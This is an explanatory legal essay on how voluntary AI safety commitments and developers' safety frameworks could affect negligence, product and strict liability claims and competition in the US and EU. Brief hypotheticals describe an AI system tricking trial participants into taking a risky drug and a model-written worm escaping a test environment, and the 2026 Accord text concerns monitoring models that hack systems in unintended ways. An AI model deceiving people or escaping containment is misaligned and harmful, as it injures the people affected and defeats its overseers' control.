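# Voluntary AI safety commitments as liability defences, evidence of duty of care and barriers to competitors

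## Safety commitments and the basics of liability

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to test their systems, guard them against misuse and, in some cases, withhold them from release. No law required the first of them. Most come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These promises may affect lawsuits after accidents and competition from other companies in ways the developers did not intend.

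People make three claims about the effects of voluntary AI safety commitments. The first is that they help developers defend against liability, because a company that did what it and its peers promised will look careful to a judge or jury. The second is that they help plaintiffs, who can use a company's own words against it. The third is that they protect incumbents, because promises that suit large firms may become rules that small firms struggle to meet.

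A voluntary safety commitment can serve as a liability defence, as evidence of a duty of care and as a barrier to competitors because it sets out in writing a level of precaution against which anyone can measure conduct. After an accident, the developer will try to show that it reached that level, and the injured person will try to show that it fell short. Legislators can also copy the text into law, which every competitor must then follow, including those that had no part in drafting it and have far less revenue over which to spread the cost of an audit.

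*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford) explains how the second claim would work. Courts deciding whether a company was careless often look at what similar companies do. Once firms consistently take a precaution against a recognised risk, and it has become common and won experts' approval, a plaintiff can present it as industry best practice and sue a firm that skipped it. A White House meeting in August 2026 illustrates the third claim. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials there to clear up how the government would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy, but their complaint is only weak evidence that anyone lost business.

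### What the companies have promised

Seven companies made the earliest of the joint pledges at the Biden White House in July 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments. The first was a commitment to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems in areas including misuse". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

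In the first version, published in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Somebody injured by an older or weaker model could not invoke those commitments. The second version, published that September in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead uses each company's own most advanced model as the benchmark, so a newcomer could owe red-teaming on a model well behind the leaders. In both versions the companies intend the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

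The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) introduced the July pledges in stronger language, describing it as a company's "duty" to establish that a product is safe before the public can use it. "Duty" has its everyday meaning here, and courts and legislatures decide whether a legal duty exists.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Their central promise, as paraphrased in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, is that they "will not develop or deploy AI systems if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". They also agreed to publish safety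 frameworks, in which each company sets its own risk threshold. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, each company must outline when it would deem a severe risk "intolerable" and how it plans to stay below that threshold.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Wildeford, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 also had frameworks by the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. Frameworks are more detailed than the joint pledges and easier to change, because each developer can rewrite its own alone. Anthropic did so in 2026 with its pledge to pause development. Wildeford worries that a company can withdraw whenever it likes and face little immediate consequence. That is less true where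 a statute applies, such as California's SB 53, which now requires large developers to publish a framework.

Two other kinds of document cover particular models and their behaviour. A system card reports which tests the developer ran on a model, what it found and which safeguards it added. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how the developer wants its models to act, including which requests they should refuse. Both are dated records of what the company knew and what it regarded as a fault, but neither is quite a promise. A system card mostly makes statements about the past, which are true or false when published, and a specification describes an aim that training may fail to achieve.

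### The White House Accord of September 2026

The most prominent recent commitment is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk), and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting and did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported. The text fills one page and describes four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

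1. Each company monitors "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment" (alignment being, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) and ensures that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes what goes wrong.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls from outside.
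4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives the reports.

The Accord "carries no legal weight", according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, though Trump called it "morally binding". MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that the signatories set no consequences for a breach. It also quotes Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who objects that the companies get to "define what counts as safety". Her objection has some basis in the text, which establishes no common auditor or single testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

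The wording is also inconsistent about whether the Accord is advice or a promise. Eastland reports that companies "should" put the four layers in place, but the passage reproduced in The Western Journal ends with "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A plaintiff's lawyer would quote the commitment, while a defence lawyer would quote the "should". The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and such rules could bind firms that never signed the Accord.

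Since then the arrangement has become more specific. The White House's AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December its members met the signatories and agreed on dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same day the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. The Accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But the dates make it more useful as evidence, because it is easier to prove that a company had not hired an auditor by 31 December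 than that it had failed to "empower" a team.

### What an injured person has to prove

People harmed by someone else's conduct mostly sue under tort law, which judges in the United States have developed state by state. Its main branch is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to prove that duty, breach, causation and damage are each more likely than not.

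*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a useful example. Researchers at an AI company are testing a powerful new model and prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Suppose one of those machines runs the refrigerators of a small pharmacy, and the pharmacy's vaccines spoil.

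The pharmacy must show that the developer owed it a **duty** of care, which is usually easy to show. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or property they foreseeably put at risk, and the pharmacy need not be a customer. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that defendants seldom contest this duty, though some courts might accept that a developer owes none to very distant victims.

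**Breach.** A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take the precautions that a reasonably prudent developer would have taken, which is the standard of care. The standard is objective, so ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse, but Choi adds that it doesn't require developers to apply cutting-edge research that isn't yet established in practice. If other companies run such tests only on isolated machines, the pharmacy's lawyer will cite that practice as evidence of breach.

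**Causation.** The pharmacy has to trace the worm to this developer and show that it would not have lost its vaccines if the developer had been careful. The developer may answer that no available containment measure would have worked. The harm must also be of a reasonably foreseeable kind, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. Choi finds it unpersuasive for a developer to argue that the model acted unpredictably, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens.

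**Damage.** Spoiled vaccines count as property damage, which meets this requirement. A shop next door that lost only a day's sales would find it harder to win, since courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss.

The case gets harder if a criminal, rather than the company's own staff, prompts the model to write the worm. Courts tend to treat misuse by an outsider as breaking the chain of causation when the defendant could not have foreseen it. Safety commitments may therefore hurt the companies that made them. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that developers' own acknowledgement of serious misuse will tend to support a finding that it was foreseeable, and a pledge to red-team for misuse is a public acknowledgement. They concede that some courts have still refused such claims, for instance against gun manufacturers, partly because judges thought the liability socially undesirable.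 There is little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, so these arguments rely on analogy.

Plaintiffs can also seek damages on grounds other than negligence. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was, so proof that it kept its safety commitments would not help. Judges apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are slow to add new ones. Product liability covers defective products and combines strict rules with tests of reasonableness. The mix differs by state, and courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product". Courts can also award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish a defendant, but they generally reserve them for conduct worse than carelessness, such as knowingly disregarding a serious danger.

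### Duty, breach and defence

A safety commitment can enter a negligence case at three different points, and its weight depends on which.

A promise might help to create a duty. Whether a duty exists is normally a question of law for the judge, and in the pharmacy's case the general duty already applies. A promise matters more where the law would otherwise impose no obligation, which is often the case when the danger comes from a third party. Choi lists the voluntary assumption of a duty among the ways a special obligation to protect others can arise. It is not clear that publishing a policy is enough to assume such a duty.

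More often, a commitment will serve as evidence of breach. The developer already owes a duty, and the jury has to decide what reasonable care required. A promise that the developer broke, or a practice that its rivals follow, helps the jury decide this but does not settle it. A company that promised more than reasonable care requires can break its promise without being negligent.

"Defence" can loosely mean any evidence that a developer followed accepted practice. Such evidence answers the allegation of breach, but the jury may reject it. Choi describes compliance with standards as persuasive evidence of reasonableness but not automatic proof, since an entire industry can lag behind acceptable precautions. Strictly, a defence is a rule of law that defeats or limits the claim. A safe harbour, for example, is a statutory rule that removes or reduces liability for those who meet stated conditions.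 A rebuttable presumption is weaker, because the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care only until the plaintiff proves otherwise. A company does not gain either protection by signing a pledge. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may grant such protection but advise them to do so carefully.

Suppose the developer in the pharmacy's case had signed the Accord and let the December deadline pass without hiring an auditor. The developer owed the pharmacy reasonable care before signing, so the Accord does not help the pharmacy prove duty. The missed deadline is useful evidence of breach, because six companies declared such audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". The pharmacy would still have to show that an auditor would probably have caught the flaw that let the worm escape. If the developer had hired an auditor and received a clean report, the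 jury could give the report weight and still find the containment inadequate.

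## Whether following industry practice defends a developer

A developer accused of negligence will usually want to argue that it did what other careful developers do. American courts allow this argument but don't treat it as decisive. The rule comes from a case in which the defendant lost even though it had equipped its boats much as its competitors had equipped theirs.

### Custom as evidence

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, towing barges of coal. On 8 March a station at Arlington broadcast forecasts of strong easterly winds. Four other northbound tugs stopped at the Delaware Breakwater that evening, partly because of those forecasts, according to LexPlug's *The T.J. Hooper*. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working receivers and kept going. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and two barges sank. H2O's *The T.J. Hooper* notes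 that the cargo owners had evidence that the captains would have turned back if they had heard the forecasts. The case therefore depended largely on whether the tugs should have carried radios.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) ruled against the tugs on appeal, although he accepted that the trade had no general custom of supplying radio sets. One towing line supplied them, and the others relied on sets that crew members had brought aboard for themselves, which he called "partly a toy". A suitable set was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and obviously useful. He reasoned that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but a whole trade can be slow to adopt a new device, and some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Strictly, he was deciding whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts have long read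 the passage as a statement about negligence. Syfert's *The T.J. Hooper* lists later decisions that quote it, including a 1999 Ohio appeal ruling about a train derailment.

Under section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on physical and emotional harm, following the custom of the community, or of others in like circumstances, is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, but a jury may still find negligence. Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury may still find that the defendant took reasonable care. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes the Restatement to set out judge-made law as rules. The Restatement binds no court, though judges often adopt its rules.

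Departing from industry practice tends to hurt a defendant more than compliance helps it, although the rule formally treats the two alike. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe courts as generally treating a failure to meet safety-oriented industry standards as "strongly probative of negligence". A plaintiff who points to a precaution that rivals take shows that it is feasible and affordable, whereas a defendant who followed its rivals shows only that it was no worse than they were. Compliance is also weaker evidence when the victims are not customers. Customers can leave a careless supplier, which gives an industry some commercial reason to protect them. The pharmacy whose vaccines spoiled was not a customer of any developer, so developers could all have neglected its safety without losing a sale.

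In malpractice cases, American courts have traditionally treated accepted medical practice as the standard of care itself, so a doctor who followed it normally wins. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that Choi and another legal scholar, Chinmayi Sharma, have suggested a professional standard of this kind for AI developers. Following industry practice would then be close to a complete defence, rather than just useful evidence. But states license doctors, and medical schools and specialist boards teach and test a shared body of practice. AI developers have nothing comparable, so it is safer for them to plan around the ordinary rule on custom.

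### The Hand formula

If custom doesn't decide the case, the jury needs another way to judge how much care was enough. Fifteen years later, Hand offered a test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner who omits the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

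Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI systems, says courts define reasonableness using the same three considerations. Jurors seldom see the formula, however. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is mainly useful to lawyers and economists for testing whether one more precaution would have been worth its cost.

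Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also co-wrote the article with van der Merwe, gives figures that suit such a test. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety regime would cut the risk to 1% for $10 million, an advanced one to 0.5% for $50 million, and a comprehensive one to 0.1% for $200 million. The table compares each regime with the next cheaper option, which for the basic regime is having none. Multiplying his figures gives the benefits and savings.

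| Safety regime | Extra cost | Remaining risk | Extra benefit to society | Firm's extra saving under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $40 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $150 million | 0.1% | $800 million | $20 million |

Every step saves society more than it costs. Even the last one costs $150 million and avoids $800 million in expected harm, so a developer that stopped short of the comprehensive regime would be negligent under the Hand formula, even if all its rivals had stopped there too.

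The firm's own calculation is different because it can't lose more than it owns. Under strict liability it must pay after any catastrophe, but it would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, and the victims would absorb the other $195 billion. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% therefore saves the firm an expected $50 million (1% of $5 billion), which easily justifies the basic regime. The advanced regime would cost another $40 million and save the firm only another $25 million, so a firm that cared only about money would stop at the basic regime.

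Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue that negligence gives such a firm a better reason to take more care, since a jury might then clear it altogether. This is true of the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one. If juries always found the basic regime careless, a firm that chose it would spend $10 million and face $50 million in expected damages, a total of $60 million. With the advanced regime it would spend $50 million and face at most $25 million in expected damages, so the advanced regime would be less expensive if the firm expected juries to clear it more than 60% of the time. The comprehensive regime would not be worth buying however juries ruled, because it costs $200 million and the firm's expected liability is only $100 million even if it takes no precautions.

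If a court insisted on the comprehensive regime, this firm would be better off buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy. But if most developers had settled on the advanced regime, a firm that adopted it could offer that industry custom as evidence of reasonable care. The more this improved its chances with a jury, the more reason it would have to pay for the advanced regime. The problem shrinks as companies grow. A developer with more than $200 billion in assets would bear the whole loss itself, so strict liability would give it enough reason to choose the comprehensive regime.

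### Whether frontier developers have a custom

All this assumes that developers have a common practice to follow. They may not have one, because there are few of them, they compete, and much of what they do is secret. Section 13 sets no minimum number of firms for a custom, but Hand did not find a custom when only one towing line among many followed the practice, and one careful AI company would not establish one either. A pledge is a poor substitute for a common practice, because custom is what firms ordinarily do, whatever they have promised.

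*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a stolen copy of a model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

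Those scores measure disclosure, and a company that scores zero may still guard its weights but have good reasons for not publishing the details. Still, a developer that cited industry practice in its defence after a theft would find little public evidence of that practice. Its lawyers would need testimony from people inside rival companies or from experts who had worked there.

The Seoul commitments have produced documents that are easier to compare. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks that companies published after the summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%.

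Lawyers on both sides could use that last figure. The gap between 35% and 52% shows that good practices are scattered across frameworks, so a plaintiff can often name a precaution that a rival has put in writing and the defendant has not. The defendant can reply that a practice found in only one or two frameworks isn't customary. The remaining 48% is for measures that no developer had adopted adequately, such as a numerical limit on acceptable risk. A plaintiff would compare these to the radios in The T.J. Hooper. The developer would answer that methods from established safety-critical industries may not work for AI models, and a court would have to decide whether those industries are "in like circumstances". The frameworks also change, as Anthropic's has since the comparison. Under SB 53, having a framework no longer distinguishes a careful company from any other.

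Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, thinks AI's norms are still too nascent for existing tort law to be relied on (reported in Weil 2025, *The Case for AI Liability*). Fathom, which has its own scheme to promote, sympathises with the juror who must decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, "in a very messy and very nascent field". The difficulty is real, because the jury is supposed to judge a developer by what was known and available when it acted, and both will have changed by the time of a trial. This is one reason for a developer to keep dated records of its own tests and its rivals' published methods. But the absence of a custom is not an excuse in itself, since Hand found that the tugs should have had radios even though there was no custom of carrying them.

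### Product liability

Industry practice matters less if the plaintiff can sue over a defective product, because the jury then examines the product more than the conduct of the company that made it. In an AI case, the plaintiff must first establish that the software is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought courts usually declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. By 2026, Ramakrishnan could cite several decisions that treated software itself as a product, including a federal trial judge's ruling on a Character.AI chatbot. He still regards the question as unsettled.

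Under one of California's tests for a defective design, a plaintiff who proves that the design caused the harm wins unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The standard jury instruction lists the gravity and likelihood of the harm and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design, but doesn't mention what competitors did.

In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), the California Supreme Court considered when a manufacturer can use evidence of industry practice to defend a strict product liability claim. William Kim had lost control of his Toyota pickup and argued that it was defective without electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. Toyota offered evidence that other manufacturers did not fit the system as standard on their pickups either. The court held that a manufacturer can't use such evidence to show that it acted reasonably,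 because reasonable conduct is no defence to strict liability. It can use the evidence for a narrower purpose, such as showing what the alternative design would have cost or how it would have affected the truck's usefulness. The court upheld the jury's verdict for Toyota.

Pennsylvania is stricter than many other states, which let juries hear evidence that a product met industry standards. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), a carpenter had fallen through the platform of a mobile scaffold, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the manufacturer's evidence that the scaffold met federal and industry standards. If Pennsylvania's courts come to treat AI models as products, a developer there might be unable to tell the jury that its design met an industry standard.

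Ramakrishnan has a different worry, that product claims direct jurors to the wrong facts. An automated training process finds a model's weights, so developers don't design them the way an engineer designs a bracket. The real complaint may be that the company tested too little before release or failed to watch for misuse afterwards, and neither is easily described as a design flaw. The mismatch also affects the defence, because a developer whose best evidence is a long and careful testing programme would rather have the jury consider its care than compare its model with a hypothetical alternative.

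Product liability also covers only products that have been sold or distributed. The worm that spoiled the pharmacy's vaccines escaped before any release. Ramakrishnan argues that product liability wouldn't cover such cases, the theft of stored weights, or many releases of free open-source models. Negligence would cover them, so the rule on custom would apply.

In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive settles the classification question by covering software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to software placed on the market after that date. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must presume a defect if a product breaches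 mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, or if the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant can rebut this presumption.

Following industry practice is not a defence under the directive. The nearest equivalent is a defence for developers who can prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and member states may restrict it. Because the test is what could have been known, a developer can't win by showing that its competitors hadn't looked for the defect. The assessment does take mandatory safety rules into account, so complying with them helps a developer somewhat. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and they can't recover for property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the pharmacy would have to rely on some other law for its vaccines.

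### Weil's case for strict liability

A more radical change, advocated mainly by the law professor Gabriel Weil, would extend strict liability to frontier AI itself. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. Under the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care and if it isn't in common usage. Weil thinks frontier AI development is clearly not in common usage for now, because so few organisations have the computing power to train frontier models. The dispute would then be about how much danger remains after reasonable care.

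Weil's (2024) economic argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* starts from the fact that developers impose risks on people who have no say in them. He argues that a company that must pay for the harm it causes will look for the cheapest ways to prevent it, including ways nobody has yet discovered. In his view, negligence gives it no such incentive because reasonable care requires only well-established safety practices, and a developer that follows them all has no legal reason to search for better ones. He adds that strict liability is easier to apply, since courts needn't work out what a careful company would have done in a highly technical field.

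*The T.J. Hooper* narrows the claim about established practices but does not refute it. Hand required a precaution that most of the trade had not adopted, but the radios were already on the market at a low price. A court that can blame a developer for ignoring an existing safety technique will still struggle to blame one for failing to invent a new one. This gap is serious if the most important safety methods have yet to be found, as Weil believes.

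Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would also discourage useful behaviour. A company that sells an AI model captures only part of the model's benefit to others but would have to pay for all the harm. His example is a user who asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever somebody used the answer for self-harm, it would train the model to refuse far more often than is good for the public. Under negligence, it would pay only when giving the answer was unjustified. Weil's solution is to subsidise beneficial AI through grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the company's calculation about that particular answer, and that no government is likely to run a subsidy detailed enough to do so.

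Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about which AI failures a court can find negligent. Weil argues, in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, that current science can neither predict nor prevent some model behaviour, so when that behaviour causes a failure, a court can't identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for example, cited its safety testing in *Raine*, a suit over a teenager's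 suicide.

Ramakrishnan has the stronger legal argument on this point, though a precedent about drugs that nobody should take is an imperfect guide to a model that helps millions of people and harms a few. He is also persuasive about what judges will do on their own. They have generally refused to apply the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. And if many more developers learn to build powerful models, the activity may come into common usage and fall outside the Restatement's test. Weil can accept much of this, because he wants legislatures to make the change.

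Ramakrishnan proposes one concession to plaintiffs. If a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer negligence from the malfunction alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Evidence that it followed good industry practice would then matter more than it does now, because the developer would lose unless it persuaded the jury.

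### Punitive damages

The bankruptcy problem remains. Weil would address it with punitive damages in cases that could have been far worse, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still has the money. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial tricks people into taking a risky drug, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. If the jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, Weil would add the expected value of that catastrophe, which is $2 billion, or $20 million for each of the 100 people harmed.

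The award depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put it at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million. Weil calls making this estimate a formidable challenge but points out that regulators also have to estimate such risks, and with less information, because they act before anything has gone wrong. His figure is 200 times the compensation, and he acknowledges that courts are reluctant to approve such high multiples and that most plaintiffs in AI cases probably couldn't prove the malice or recklessness that existing law requires.

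Because of that requirement, following good practice still helps a developer when it is no defence to the claim itself. A strictly liable developer must compensate the victim even if it ran the tests its peers run, acted on the results and kept to its own framework, but this conduct is good evidence that it was not recklessly indifferent to other people's safety. Ramakrishnan expects awards for pain and suffering to depend on the developer's conduct too, since juries in practice give more when they think a defendant behaved badly.

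A company that followed industry practice while knowing it was inadequate could still look reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the risk. Weil's reform would remove most of the protection that following industry practice still gives, by allowing punitive damages for uninsurable risks even where the developer had been merely negligent, or not negligent at all. Good practice would then help a developer only to the extent that it persuaded the jury that the chance of catastrophe had been small.

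## A developer's own safety policy as evidence against it

A developer that tells a jury about its careful testing programme gives the plaintiff a reason to ask whether staff followed it. American courts do not treat breaking an internal rule as automatically negligent, but they disagree about when a jury may treat the breach as evidence of negligence. The disagreement matters for frontier developers because a safety framework may include precautions that no rival takes.

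### Three states' answers

California courts readily admit an organization's own safety rules as evidence against it. In January 1962 Abraham Weber, a Los Angeles police officer driving to a suspected bank robbery, hit Arthur Dillenbeck's car at an intersection, fatally injuring him. Witnesses testified that Dillenbeck had a green light, and several put Weber's speed at between 40 and 60 miles an hour. The police department's training bulletins advised officers to slow to about 15 miles an hour when crossing a blind intersection against a signal. The trial judge kept the bulletins from the jury, which found for the city by ten votes to two. The California Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968).

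The court reasoned that an employer who writes a safety rule has already weighed the public's safety against the needs of the job. That judgment can help jurors who would otherwise have only the vague standard of "due care" to apply. The court added that disobeying a safety rule may itself be careless, whatever the rule requires. For both reasons, it considered an employee's breach of a company rule more persuasive evidence than a departure from industry custom.

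The city objected that the bulletins were only informative. The court replied that the label didn't matter, and that even a guideline that left room for discretion was admissible if it showed specifically how the employer had balanced safety and efficiency. A rule so general that it merely restated the duty to be careful would be inadmissible. A promise to develop AI responsibly would probably be too general, while a rule that staff must run a particular test before giving a model internet access would be specific enough. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, warns companies that plaintiffs can recast aspirational statements as a self-imposed duty, but in California the specific parts of a framework are the greater risk.

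An employer can still tell the jury that it was being overly cautious when it wrote the rule, or that the rule did not suit the circumstances. The court's example of a possibly overcautious rule was a bulletin telling officers to assume that all other motorists were partially deaf. A developer could make the same argument about an unusually strict test, but the argument would sound less convincing if applied to the audits that the Accord's signatories called critical to a safe future.

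New York gives more protection to companies that set themselves high standards. At the Metropolitan Opera, a man with Parkinson's disease was returning to his seat after the lights had dimmed when he lost his balance and knocked Estelle Gilson down four steps. Under the opera's guidelines, staff were supposed to escort ticket holders with a flashlight when the lights were low. In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005), the majority of the New York Court of Appeals held that these guidelines went beyond ordinary care and so could not be a basis for liability. The dissenting judge would have let a jury decide whether the staff had been careless.

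In *Pomahac v TrizecHahn 1065 Ave. of Ams., LLC*, a case about floor mats in wet weather, a New York court accepted that a company's breach of its own policy may be some evidence of negligence, unless the policy demands more than reasonable care. USLAW's *internal policies the manage risk without raising standards of care*, a defence-side article, calls this kind of protection a safe harbour. The protection is limited because a company that falls below ordinary care remains liable, however strict its policy was.

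The New York rule is awkward to apply to AI because a judge can't decide whether a policy exceeds ordinary care without first deciding what ordinary care is. Most judges have been to a theatre and can form a view about ushers and flashlights, but few would know how securely a prudent developer isolates a model during testing. The developer's own framework may be some of the best evidence on that question.

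In Texas, a plaintiff needs evidence of the standard of care besides the defendant's own policy. The Texas Supreme Court held in *FFE Transportation Services, Inc. v. Larry Fulgham and Debra Fulgham* (2004) that a self-imposed policy, "taken alone", does not establish what a reasonably prudent operator would do. Larry Fulgham, a trucker, was driving in 1998 when the assembly connecting his trailer to his tractor broke loose and both overturned. The company that owned the trailer inspected its fleet every 60 days, although federal regulations required only an annual inspection. Fulgham's expert thought 60 days reasonable because the company had chosen it, but he knew of no industry standard, and the trial judge excluded his opinion.

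That ruling concerns the standard of care and does not settle whether a policy can create a duty. The court quoted an earlier federal court's statement that it would be unfair to penalise hospitals that set themselves higher standards than neighbouring hospitals. It also required expert evidence, because jurors don't know how often to inspect a refrigerated trailer. They know even less about containing an AI agent, so a Texas plaintiff would need an expert to describe what other prudent developers do.

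### When a promise creates a duty

Plaintiffs sometimes need a company's promise to show that it owed them a duty of care at all. The law usually doesn't require people to help a stranger, but someone who starts to help must use reasonable care. A claim that they failed to do so is called "negligent undertaking".

Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, set out in the Kansas case *Cunningham v Braum's Ice Cream*, covers anyone who undertakes services that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's property. They are liable for physical harm caused by their carelessness, but only if it increased the risk or the victim relied on them. Section 324A, quoted in the Kansas Court of Appeals' *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, extends the rule to third parties, such as a worker hurt by a lift that an outside firm inspected for the building's owner. The worker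 can base his claim on the owner's reliance on the inspection as well as his own, or on the firm having taken over a duty that the owner owed him. California has also adopted section 324A, according to Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*.

Publishing a safety framework would seldom satisfy these conditions, because courts look for action as well as stated intentions. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court found no undertaking by parents who had told their son that there should be no alcohol at a party on their property but did nothing more to prevent it. A developer does act on its framework when it runs the tests it has promised, but it is testing its own product for its own business, so it is doubtful that it is providing a service to anyone else.

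It is easier to show that the tests are meant to protect other people, at least when a developer checks whether its model could help somebody attack a power grid. But the defendant must also have undertaken to provide that protection. In *Elephant Insurance Company, LLC v. Lorraine Kenyon*, a driver skidded off a wet road, and her insurer's call-centre employee told her to go ahead and take pictures. Another car killed her husband while he was taking them. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2022 that the insurer had not undertaken to protect the couple by handling her claim, and that its failure to give a safety warning was an omission. A developer that never promised a particular safeguard could make the same argument about leaving it out.

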